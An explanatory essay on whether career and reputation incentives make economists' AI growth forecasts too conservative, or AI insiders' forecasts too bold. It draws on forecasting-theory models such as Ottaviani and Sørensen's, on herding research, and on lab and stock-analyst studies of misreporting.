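# Do reputation and career incentives make AI forecasts too conservative?

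## The two charges and what would count as evidence for them

Economists and people who work in AI have disagreed for several years about how much AI will change the economy, and how soon. Many economists expect a modest rise in productivity. Many people at AI companies, and at organisations that study the dangers of AI, expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Their timelines (forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive) also tend to be short, putting the date within a few years. Each side has an explanation for the other's forecasts that concerns what forecasters stand to lose or gain by being wrong in one direction rather than the other, and has little to do with the technology.

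The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

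Company leaders expect something very different. Demis Hassabis, the founder of the lab that became Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that if progress stays exponential, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. In the passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he acknowledged that exponential progress is not certain to continue.

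### The charge against economists and forecasters

Critics of the low forecasts say that forecasters lose more standing, income or publication chances for wrongly predicting radical change than for wrongly predicting continuity. The argument does not assume that economists are foolish or especially dishonest. Suppose an economist privately gives explosive growth by 2040 a one-in-four chance. If she publishes that and growth stays at 2%, colleagues remember her as the one who fell for the hype. If she publishes something near the trend and growth explodes, her reputation suffers little because almost everyone she knows made the same mistake. So she shades her forecast, reporting a number closer to the consensus than her honest estimate. Her colleagues do the same. Each then treats the others' numbers as evidence, and the consensus looks firmer than the private opinions behind it.

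Economists say forecasters herd when they move their forecasts toward one another's regardless of what their private information implies. Herding makes a forecast conservative, which here means closer to past trends or to the consensus than the forecaster's own evidence warrants.

Academics face the penalty partly through peer review, in which other specialists advise a journal's editor on whether to publish a manuscript. These referees may ask for precise methods that can't be applied to questions about an unprecedented technology. The economist George Akerlof calls the general problem "hardness bias", meaning that economics over-rewards precise methods at the expense of important questions.

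Superforecasters work under a different system. A superforecaster is a person whom tournament organisers have certified as highly accurate, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve soon. The organisers use a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is in. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The Brier score is also proper, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is

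p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

and the report affects only the second term. Someone who believes 20% and says 20% expects a score of 0.16; saying 5% instead makes it 0.1825. On paper, then, superforecasters have no reason to shade. But nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050, and a forecaster's reputation has to come from somewhere in the meantime.

### The opposite charge

Predicting transformation soon can also bring rewards. An AI company that loses money needs investors, and human-level AI in three years is a better reason to invest than a useful product that businesses adopt slowly. A safety organisation needs donors and recruits, and both are easier to attract when the problem looks close. Acemoglu makes this argument about company leaders, whose wealth and political influence "have multiplied astronomically", in a passage in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Jessica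 Taylor, a former safety researcher, made the same charge against the field in a 2019 essay, so it does not come only from outsiders.

This charge goes beyond salesmanship because forecasters may suffer very little when their short timelines fail. They can move the date back two years, and loose definitions of AGI leave room to argue about whether the forecast failed at all. By then they already have the funding. The misreporting here would be exaggeration, meaning that the reported forecast is further from the consensus than the forecaster's honest estimate.

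The safe forecast depends on the consensus around the forecaster, though. In an office where everybody expects AGI by 2029, an employee who repeats that date despite private doubts is herding just as much as the economist who repeats 2%. Scepticism also draws criticism outside such offices. *The Economist* attacked Acemoglu in 2026, probably over his views on AI and liberalism, according to Knuchel (2026), in *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*.

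### From Keynes to the fire alarm

The idea that reputation favours conventional mistakes is much older than the argument about AI. Keynes (1936), in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, applied it to long-term investors whose funds answer to committees, boards or banks. To do their job, these investors must look eccentric and rash to average opinion. Success only confirms their reputation for rashness, and if they fail in the short run, which is very likely, others judge them harshly. This is why, he wrote, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." In his account, unconventional investors are not only punished more for errors but also lose standing when they are right.

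In the same chapter, Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which the prize goes to whoever best guesses the other entrants' favourite faces, so nobody gains by naming the face they find prettiest. He also described a convention of assuming that the present state of affairs will continue unless there are specific reasons to expect a change, although experience makes this very unlikely over the long run (the passage is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Keynes's General Theory, chapter 12*, 2009). In all these passages, Keynes was writing about people who managed money and were judged on short-run results. Applying them to economists writing about AI is an analogy, and Keynes offered the remark about reputation as worldly wisdom, without data.

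Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied a similar idea to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The essay starts with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When they were with two actors who feigned indifference, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

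Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish more than they fear wasting effort. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving the room is no longer embarrassing. He argues that AGI will never have such an alarm. A sober person will be able to explain away each advance, so it won't be socially safe to say that AGI is near at any point before it exists.

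The experiment, however, tested whether students acted on a possible danger, which is different from forecasting it. A student could sit still and privately put the chance of fire at 60%. To argue from the smoke-filled room to a bias in published forecasts, one has to explain how the fear of embarrassment changes the numbers forecasters publish.

### Four ways an incentive can act

The simpler charge is that people misreport what they believe. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered much more tentatively: emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers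 to. Yudkowsky concluded that the earlier confidence had been a performance for the audience. That may be right, but he also mentions that Hassabis was in the room and that the panellists knew DeepMind might do whatever they named, which is reason enough to hesitate. And if, as Yudkowsky also argues, people who talk about distant AGI mostly have no model of progress, the panellists probably had no honest estimate to misreport.

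Forecasters can also avoid the topic. Two of the famous researchers on that panel stayed quiet while the others spoke, and Yudkowsky does not report what the two thought. Silence is hard to use as evidence because it leaves no forecast to check. If economists who take explosive growth seriously write about something else, the average of published forecasts can be too low even though each one is sincere.

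Or people may come to believe what serves their interests. Yudkowsky imagines a researcher who finds it comfortable to think that nothing useful can yet be done about AI safety, because that leaves time for more interesting work. Motivated reasoning could also push forecasts in the other direction. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) list it among the possible causes of unrealistic growth expectations, although their main explanation is that people in AI extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. Someone whose beliefs have changed in this way will give the same answer in private as in public.

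Two professions can disagree about AI without anyone changing their mind or misreporting a belief. This can happen through a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who enters or stays in a group. For example, a student who expects AI to remake the economy by 2030 might take a job at an AI company, while another with the same grades who thinks that new technologies spread slowly might start a doctorate in economics. If thousands of students choose this way, the two professions will disagree. A profession's rewards can still contribute to a selection effect if they draw in people with one outlook and drive out people with another.

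### Capability and effect

Acemoglu's 0.07 points is a forecast of what AI does to the economy, and Hassabis's two to three years is a forecast of what AI can do, so they do not directly contradict each other. Moll and Imas, for example, are bold about capability and cautious about its economic effect. They write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that explosive growth would require several conditions to hold at once. For example, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates instead of shifting their money to goods that still need human labour or scarce materials.

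It is fairer to compare Acemoglu's forecast with Amodei's suggestion, which Moll and Imas cite, that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15% a year. At those rates, an economy grows to four to eight times its size in fifteen years.

The link between the two kinds of forecast is disputed. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's institute, model three scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15% a year. Publishing a figure like 15% in a scenario is fairly safe for an economist, because a scenario without a probability cannot turn out wrong. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that experts disagree mainly about how fast capabilities will advance, whereas Karger,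 Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, conclude from a survey that they disagree mainly about the effects of highly capable systems.

This distinction is a problem for the charge against economists. If fear of looking gullible fully explained their forecasts, they should be timid about capability too, since claims about capability sound most like science fiction. An economist who calls the capabilities explosion real, under their own name, and then forecasts 4 or 5% growth has already taken some of the risk of looking gullible.

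### Telling an incentive effect from honest disagreement

According to Karger and colleagues, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu, and the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the gap to the inputs. People with no stake in the answer could disagree this much. All three are economists, so a penalty that their whole profession shares does not readily explain the difference.

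The wider gap may have a similar cause. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes economists who almost uniformly expect an effect on growth below 3% a year, and AI insiders whose forecasts run as high as 30%. Such camps have not come together even when people were rewarded for understanding the other side or spent weeks in structured debate. The article argues that the debaters' arguments are weak evidence, so people rightly stay near their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI. This is plausible, but people whose beliefs had been shaped by career incentives would be just as hard to persuade, so the failure of debate doesn't show which explanation is right.

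It is more useful to look for changes in what people report when the stakes change but the evidence does not. The simplest way to do this is to make forecasts anonymous. If economists then forecast higher growth, they were shading their public forecasts down, and if AI company staff then give longer timelines, they were exaggerating in public. If the answers don't change, that would count against misreporting, provided the respondents trusted the promise of anonymity, but it would not rule out motivated belief or selection.

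Job security works in a similar way. An economist with a permanent post has less to fear from an odd forecast than one who is looking for a job, and a former AI employee who has sold their shares has less to gain from a short timeline. The best comparison follows the same people before and after their position changes, because older and younger economists differ in much besides security. Acemoglu has about as much security as the profession can offer and was still criticising most claims about AI in June 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*. Fear for his career therefore probably doesn't explain his forecast, though he is only one case.

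Forecasters have more reason to report their beliefs honestly when they bet money on them. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth in real GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, which is good evidence that they sincerely doubt growth will explode. But they call 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline, and they could privately expect 8% and still be happy to take the bet, so it is poor evidence about shading, or publishing a lower forecast than they believe. A bet can detect shading only if its threshold is close to the published forecast.

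The last kind of evidence is a pattern of errors in one direction. If economists shade their forecasts, then over many questions AI should arrive sooner or do more than they said. If companies exaggerate, it should arrive later or do less than they said. A single surprise is weak evidence, because a hundred forecasters who all missed the same breakthrough have in effect made one mistake. Selected anecdotes are even weaker. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a fission chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one, but also concedes that people who called powered flight decades away were right for a long time. Errors in one direction can also have causes other than reputation. In 1901, two years before the Wrights flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and concern for his reputation is unlikely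 to explain a forecast he made to his brother.

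## What economic theory predicts about forecasters who care about reputation

Economists built formal models of how reputation affects forecasts long before they argued about AI. Most of these models assume only that the forecaster wants other people to think she is well informed, which can be enough to make her misreport what she believes. They don't assume, as critics of low AI forecasts do, that wrong forecasts of change are punished more heavily than wrong forecasts of continuity.

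### Why an honest forecast can look bad

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) models a person who forecasts a number, such as economic growth. The forecaster and her audience share a prior, which is the estimate that public information supports. She also has a private signal. Forecasters mostly see the same figures but interpret them with different models, so the signal can be whatever her own model adds. She publishes a forecast, and later everyone sees the outcome. "The market", meaning employers, clients and colleagues, then uses the forecast and the outcome to judge how reliable her signals are, which she doesn't know herself.

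Suppose the shared prior is that growth will be 2%, with a precision of 3, and her signal says 10%, with a precision of 1. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so a higher figure means a more reliable source. Her honest forecast is the average of the two estimates, weighted by precision:

(3 × 2% + 1 × 10%) / 4 = 4%

If the market graded her on the squared distance between her published number and the outcome, she could do no better than 4%. But the market wants to know what she adds to public information, so it removes the part that everyone already knew. If it believes that she reports honestly, it can work back from her forecast to her signal:

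signal = 4 × forecast − 3 × 2%

A forecast of 4% therefore reveals a signal of 10%. She herself expects growth of 4%, so she expects her signal to look six points too high. She would rather have the market think that her signal was 4%, and to achieve that she publishes

(3 × 2% + 1 × 4%) / 4 = 2.5%

The forecaster thinks 4% is a better forecast than 2.5%, but she publishes 2.5% because it makes her look as if her private evidence pointed directly to the right answer.

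The model treats booms and slumps alike. If her signal had been −6%, her honest forecast would have been zero and she would have published 1.5%. So shading does not require an asymmetric penalty, but it does require a consensus. Without public information, the market would have nothing to remove and she would report honestly. The more reliable the prior is compared with her signal, the more of her disagreement she hides, and in this example she hides three quarters of it. Many decades of data support the consensus on long-run growth, so under this model economists have a strong reason to shade their long-run growth forecasts toward it.

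### Why a wise audience gets vague forecasts

The forecast of 2.5% helps her only if the market takes it at face value. If the market realizes what she is doing, it infers from 2.5% that her signal was 10%, and she has to publish about 2.1% to pass for someone whose signal was 4%. If the market realizes that too, she has to publish 2.03%. Her forecasts move toward 2%, where they carry no information. If the market can decode a rule for turning signals into exact numbers, she won't want to follow it.

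Game theorists call this situation cheap talk, because a message affects the sender only through what the audience concludes from it. In an equilibrium, the audience interprets the messages correctly and the sender has no reason to change them. This model always has an equilibrium in which the forecaster reveals only whether her signal was above or below the consensus. If the prior has a standard deviation of two percentage points, someone who hears "above trend" should expect growth of about 2.8%, whether her signal was 3% or 10%. This estimate is unbiased, since growth will average 2.8% over all the occasions when she says "above trend". But when her signal is 10%, her evidence supports a forecast of 4%, and her audience never finds out.

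The theory predicts that economists who care about their reputation will make vague statements, such as "AI will probably raise growth somewhat", if readers understand their incentive. If readers are more trusting, it predicts that these economists will publish exact figures that are too close to the trend. Acemoglu's exact estimate of 0.07 points a year is consistent with a trusting audience, but also with an economist who reports what he believes.

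Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) repeat a report from *The Economist* in their later survey of the theory, *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, that a group of London dustmen had forecast the economy surprisingly well. They joke that the dustmen presumably had no reputation as forecasters to protect. The story is very little evidence, since amateurs can also get lucky.

### Yes-or-no questions

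Much of the argument about AI concerns events that either happen or don't, and the theory has a sharper result for these. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses an expert who receives a yes-or-no signal. If the signal is right 75% of the time, she reports it honestly only when the consensus probability is between 25% and 75%, and outside that range her answer carries no information.

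Suppose a forecaster is asked whether annual growth will exceed 10% at some point before 2040. The consensus probability is 5%, but her signal is yes. Using Bayes' rule to combine the consensus with her signal raises her own probability to about 14%. "No" is still much more likely to be right, so she says no, as she would have if her signal had been no. If the consensus had been 30%, a yes signal would have raised her probability to 56%, and she would have said yes.

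Letting her publish "14%" would not help, because the audience would infer that her signal was yes, and she expects that signal to look wrong about six times out of seven. A profession in which everyone answers no could therefore include any number of people whose own evidence points to yes. Likewise, in a group whose consensus probability is 95%, everyone could answer yes even if many of them had private doubts.

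### Copying the person who spoke first

In these models, the forecaster moves toward an estimate that everyone already shares, but she may also copy a particular colleague. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who decide whether to invest after seeing what another manager did. Smart managers receive an informative signal and dumb ones receive pure noise, but no manager knows which type he is. Smart managers tend to receive the same signal, even when it is wrong, because the same unforeseeable shock misleads all of them.

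A manager may get a bad signal about an investment just after another manager has invested. If she declines, observers learn that the two had opposite signals. Smart managers' signals usually agree, so both managers look more likely to be dumb. If she invests too and the project fails, observers can blame a shock that would have misled any smart manager. She therefore ignores her own signal and copies the other manager. This protects her career, but the firm's owners lose the benefit of her information. Keynes made a similar point when he wrote that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally.

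Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding usually doesn't depend on this tendency of smart managers to err together, although Scharfstein and Stein had thought it did. Suppose everyone starts out 60% confident that the investment is good, and each manager's signal is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. The leader gets a good signal and invests. The follower gets a bad one, which cancels the good one and leaves the probability at 60%. Investing is still the choice more likely to look right, so she invests. In this version of the model, only a starting probability of exactly 50% rules out herding by the follower. In a long enough line of managers, herding starts whatever the starting probability.

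An economist who writes about AI and growth after a famous colleague is in roughly the follower's position. Yet Aghion and Bunel reused Acemoglu's formula and published an estimate at least seven times as high, so they did not herd completely. Partial herding is harder to rule out, because nobody knows what they would have published if Acemoglu had written nothing.

### When the prize goes to the best forecast

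Some forecasters have a reason to stand out. *The Wall Street Journal*, for instance, has ranked the economists in its twice-yearly survey by accuracy, and the person at the top of such a ranking gets most of the attention. Ottaviani and Sørensen treat this as a winner-take-all contest among a very large number of forecasters. To win, a forecaster has to be exactly right, and she splits the prize with everyone else who is. Her expected reward is proportional to

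(probability that her forecast is exactly right) / (number of rivals who would also be right)

The forecaster in the earlier example, with a prior of 2% and a signal of 10%, is most likely to be right if she publishes 4%. Moving to 4.2% barely lowers her chance of being right, because a probability curve is almost flat near its peak. She also has fewer rivals at 4.2%, because they all give weight to the same prior and cluster around 2%. She benefits from raising her forecast further until the drop in her chance of being right outweighs the gain from having fewer rivals nearby.

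When everybody in the contest reasons this way, the weight *a* that each puts on the private signal solves the equation

3a² + a − 1 = 0

which gives about 0.43. An honest forecaster would give the signal a weight of 0.25. In the contest, she therefore publishes about 5.5%.

Contests lead forecasters to exaggerate their private opinions in both directions. A commentator whose evidence points to AGI in 2032 may announce 2029, and one who is mildly sceptical may announce that it will never happen. Forecasters have the same incentive on any platform that gives most of the prize to the top of a leaderboard. The exaggeration does not destroy information, because a reader who knows how the contest works can convert an announced forecast of 5.5% back into a private signal of 10%, and then into an honest forecast of 4%. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that judging forecasters only against one another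 may therefore produce more informative forecasts than judging each on her own record.

The contest makes forecasters bold because the whole prize goes to the winners, and rivalry alone would not have this effect. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that experts who care how their ability compares with that of others behave just like experts who care only about their own, provided that their signals are independent and rewards rise in proportion to the market's confidence.

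### Mixing the two incentives

Most forecasters presumably want to look reliable and would also enjoy being the one who got it right. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two incentives in one objective,

U = R^δ × C^(1 − δ)

where R is the reward for reputation, C is the reward from the contest, and δ is the weight on reputation. They summarise the balance as θ = δ/(1 − δ), so a θ of zero means that only the contest matters. Their formula gives these results for the growth example (the scale of θ depends on the units of precision):

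| θ, the weight on reputation relative to the contest | Published forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% |
| 0.375 | 4%, the honest forecast |
| 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 0.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.67 or more | No number that fully reveals the signal |

Forecasts are honest at only one value of θ, the weight on reputation, where the two distortions cancel out. Marinovic and colleagues call this a knife edge. As θ rises above that value, the forecast moves back toward 2%, and once θ reaches 0.67, the market can no longer infer the exact signal.

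Career concerns can therefore make forecasts either too timid or too bold. To know which, researchers have to measure how much a particular group of forecasters gains from looking sound and how much from being right when others are wrong (the contest incentive). When Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to published forecasts of US growth, the contest incentive dominated.

### Boldness as a sign of skill

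All of this assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how good her signal is. If she does, she can use a forecast far from the consensus to suggest that her signal is good. Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, mainly showed that stock analysts tend to stay closer to earlier expectations, and to one another, than their information justifies. But later theorists also drew from his model the idea that extreme forecasts indicate precise information.

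With the same prior of 2% and signal of 10%, a forecaster whose signal has a precision of 1 honestly forecasts 4%, and one whose signal has a precision of 9 honestly forecasts 8%. An audience that sees a forecast of 8% will think well of the forecaster, which tempts the weaker one to go above 4%. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that, in a model like this one, the temptation arises when forecasters know their own ability and the audience expects them to report their honest best estimates.

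Among forecasters who know their own ability, a firm consensus makes a departure from it more impressive, whereas in the original example it made the forecaster shade more. According to Marinovic and colleagues, the pull toward exaggeration dominates when the prior is precise enough. On yes-or-no questions, a few very able experts will now dare to say yes even if the consensus probability is 5%. Because only able people dare, they keep some of the credit when they turn out to be wrong. This result conflicts with Keynes's view that unconventional investors lost standing even when they were right.

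Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole extended the signalling argument in a 1996 model. In it, a manager exaggerates when she knows how precise her information is and the market judges her only by her decisions, without checking them against the outcome. Marinovic and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a forecaster who doesn't know her ability. They write that if nobody could observe the outcome, she would always report the prior to hide the noise in her signal.

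Forecasts about AI in 2050 are close to this case, since no one can check them for decades. The theory therefore makes contradictory predictions about some of the forecasts that matter most. It predicts boldness if forecasters know how good they are, and repetition of the consensus if they don't. It seems doubtful that forecasters know how good they are at predicting a technology without precedent. An economist with a long record on inflation, for example, may have no idea whether that record carries over to AI. The prediction that forecasters will repeat the consensus therefore looks somewhat stronger here than the prediction that they will be bold.

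The models also differ on the effect of age. In Prendergast and Stole's model, young managers are rash and older ones are set in their ways. Christopher Avery and Judith Chevalier predicted in 1999 that young managers would be cautious, because they know little about their own ability, and that older ones would be bold. An economist who becomes bolder after getting a permanent post would fit Avery and Chevalier's account and count against Prendergast and Stole's.

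Boldness is also an unreliable sign of a forecaster's ability. Aharoni, Einhorn and Zeng (2017) analysed a game between two analysts whose pay depends on their relative accuracy. They showed that strong analysts could stay near the consensus while weak ones move far from it, the reverse of what most researchers expect.

### Whose consensus?

These incentives can push forecasts of AI's effects up or down, because a forecaster who responds to them moves her forecast toward whatever the people who judge her already believe. This produces low forecasts among economists who expect growth to continue at about 2%, and high ones in a company where everyone expects explosive growth.

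Suppose an employee of such a company has colleagues who expect growth of 10%, with a precision of 3, while her own signal is 2%, with a precision of 1. Her honest forecast is 8%, but she publishes 9.5%. The economist in the original example privately expects 4% but publishes 2.5%. Their private estimates differ by four percentage points and their published ones by seven. Concern for reputation can therefore exaggerate both the disagreement between two groups and the agreement within each.

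The same reasoning applies to AGI timelines. If a safety group expects AGI in three years and one member's own evidence points to fifteen, her honest estimate, which combines the two, is six years, but she will publish three years and nine months. A forecaster who doubts her group's view may also protect her reputation by working on something else. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that their theory could help explain how scientists choose research topics.

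Low forecasts can also be honest. Suppose growth will be 10%, and a hundred economists have independent signals that average 10%. Each combines her signal with a shared prior, and the average of their honest forecasts is 4%. Someone who could see all hundred signals would forecast about 9.8%. As Marinovic and colleagues point out, an average of honest forecasts gives too much weight to the prior, because every forecaster has already included it. Economists who write about AI read many of the same papers, so their signals are far from independent and the gap would be smaller. But if AI proves transformative, their average forecast will probably have been too low even if they were all honest.

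A better test compares each forecast with its error. If forecasters are honest, the two are uncorrelated. If they shade their forecasts toward the trend, even the forecasts furthest from it tend not to go far enough, and if they exaggerate their departures from the trend, those forecasts tend to go too far. This test requires many resolved questions, and none about AI's long-run effect on growth have resolved yet.

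### Incentives that favour one direction

Theorists have to assume a directional bias in the reward to get forecasts that lean the same way whatever the consensus is. In an extension they call partisan forecasting, Marinovic and colleagues add a quantity, β, to the reward for reputation. The market then thinks best of a forecaster whose signal was somewhat higher than the outcome if β is positive, or somewhat lower if β is negative. Forecasts shift in the direction the market rewards. The shift grows with the size of β and the precision of the forecaster's own information, and it shrinks as public information becomes more precise.

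They had stock analysts in mind. Optimism about a company can help an analyst keep her access to its managers, and it can help her employer win the company's investment-banking business and earn trading commissions.

The charge against economists implies a negative β, because it holds that colleagues penalize a forecaster less for erring on the sober side, while the charge against AI companies and safety groups implies a positive β. The model derives what follows from β, but only evidence about pay, publication and promotion can establish that β exists. Ordinary shading needs a firm consensus, whereas a partisan lean has most room where public information is poor. Public information is much poorer about growth in 2040 than about growth next year.

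### How far to discount a forecaster with an incentive

Consider an economist who would say "no transformation" 95% of the time if her evidence supported it, and 80% of the time if it didn't. A reader who starts out undecided gives a 50% chance that her evidence supports it. After she says "no transformation", Bayes' rule gives

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 54%

Her statement barely changes the reader's estimate. With a weaker incentive, she might say it only 20% of the time when her evidence pointed the other way. The same statement would then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 83%.

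An economist's incentive to say "no transformation" makes her statement weaker evidence against transformation, but doesn't turn it into evidence for transformation. Readers who notice the incentive sometimes treat the statement as a sign that transformation is coming. That would make sense only if she were more likely to say it when her evidence pointed toward transformation, and no model described here implies that. The same arithmetic applies to a chief executive who would announce that AGI will arrive within three years 95% of the time with good evidence and 80% of the time without it, so that announcement also raises the reader's probability only to 54%.

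A forecast is stronger evidence when it goes against the forecaster's incentive. The economist with the strong incentive predicts transformation 20% of the time when her evidence supports it and 5% of the time when it doesn't. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that her evidence supported transformation should therefore raise that to 80% after hearing her predict it. Investors seem to reason this way. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices respond more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. But a departure from the consensus doesn't deserve this extra weight when the forecaster profits from standing out, because it then follows the incentive.

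Agreement among many forecasters can make up for weak individual testimony, but only if they form their views independently. Suppose ten economists with the strong incentive all say "no transformation". If each responds to the same evidence independently of the others, the reader can raise the probability of no transformation from 50% to about 85%. If nine of them copied the first, the reader should raise it only to 54%, the same as after hearing one economist.

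## Experiments and career records of economic forecasters

In theory, career concerns can make forecasters either too timid or too bold, so researchers have had to look at what forecasters actually do. They have mostly studied stock analysts and economists who predict growth, because both groups publish many forecasts that outsiders can soon check. But outsiders can't tell what a forecaster privately believed by checking the forecast against the outcome.

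### A game with coloured balls

Laboratory experimenters can control what a forecaster knows. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, ran a game at Bocconi University in Milan with 94 participants, who played either reporters or evaluators. Each ball had a coloured shell around a coloured core and came from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, the shell and core always matched. In the uninformative urn, the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter saw the shell, without knowing which urn the ball came from, and told the evaluator a colour. The evaluator then saw the core and stated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when that probability was higher, so she was paid for seeming well informed.

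Blue cores were always more common than orange ones, at 60% in some rounds and 80% in others, and everyone knew the percentage in each round. A reporter had to say "blue" if the shell was blue, but if it was orange she could say "orange" or pretend it was blue. She had to decide which she would do before she saw the ball.

When 60% of cores were blue, an orange shell meant a two-in-three chance of an orange core, so an honest reporter would probably look right. When 80% were blue, an orange shell raised the chance of an orange core from 20% to only 43%, so an honest report of "orange" would probably look wrong. In theory, reporters should then always say "blue".

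Once they had some practice, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time in the 60% rounds and 37% in the 80% rounds. A firmer consensus led to more misreporting, as the theory predicts. Reporters differed widely, however. About 41% misreported most of the time in both conditions, and 30% were mostly honest in both. Only 15% switched from mostly honest to mostly dishonest when the consensus became firmer.

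In a 2019 version of the paper, Meloso and colleagues highlighted two results that standard theory had not predicted. One was that so many reporters told the truth when it cost them money, perhaps because some people dislike lying. In the 80% rounds, honesty lowered a reporter's expected rating by about 10 points out of 100. The later version places more emphasis on the dishonesty in the 60% rounds, where honest reporting could have been an equilibrium and paid very slightly better. In most earlier experiments on advice, people told the truth more often than theory predicted.

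The other unexpected result concerned the evaluators. These are the average probabilities they gave that the ball had come from the informative urn:

| Report and core | 60% of cores blue | 80% of cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Said blue, core was blue | 54% | 56% |
| Said blue, core was orange | 35% | 30% |
| Said orange, core was orange | 59% | 59% |
| Said orange, core was blue | 15% | 17% |

In the 80% rounds, most reporters with an orange shell said "blue", so a report of "blue" revealed little about the reporter's information. Evaluators should therefore have reacted less to whether it was right, but they reacted more. After a wrong "blue", they put the chance of the informative urn at 30%, when the reporters' actual behaviour justified 44%. Meloso and colleagues reproduced this mistake with a model in which evaluators take accuracy as a sign of honesty and error as a sign of lying. The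 mistake made misreporting less profitable, but still more profitable than honesty.

The table also shows something close to the asymmetric penalty that critics suspect in economics. In the 80% rounds, reporters who said "orange" got about 2 points more than those who said "blue" when both were right, and 13 points less when both were wrong. This penalty arose without any prejudice against orange, and the rules of the game explain much of it. Nobody could say "orange" without having seen an orange shell, so a wrong "orange" proved that the urn was uninformative, whereas a reporter who wrongly said "blue" might only have been playing safe. Something similar could happen among economists, because if everyone knows that many people repeat the consensus, a failed consensus forecast is weak evidence about the person who made it.

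In a further test, participants faced a computer program that treated every report as honest. This raised the share of honest plans by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds, in the 60% rounds, but made no real difference in the 80% rounds. An audience's trust made people more honest only when their own evidence was strong enough to outweigh the consensus. This is discouraging for questions such as explosive growth, where the consensus among economists is much firmer than 80%. However, the participants earned about €36 and had no careers to protect.

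### Bold analysts and their jobs

Stock analysts, whom brokerage houses employ to forecast companies' earnings, do have careers at stake. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them after bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even among analysts of similar accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to issue timely forecasts and revised their forecasts more often, as if they knew about these risks.

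The penalty seems to be modest. *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, a master's dissertation (Marcelino, 2015), repeated the test on US data from 1983 to 2013. In an average year, 10.6% of analysts stopped forecasting. The least accurate 5% were 1.7 percentage points more likely to stop than the rest. Among these inaccurate analysts, experienced ones were about 3 points less likely to stop than young ones, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Bold analysts were also more likely to disappear from the data. But the effects were smaller than in the original study and weakened after 2003, when US regulators acted against conflicts of interest on Wall Street.

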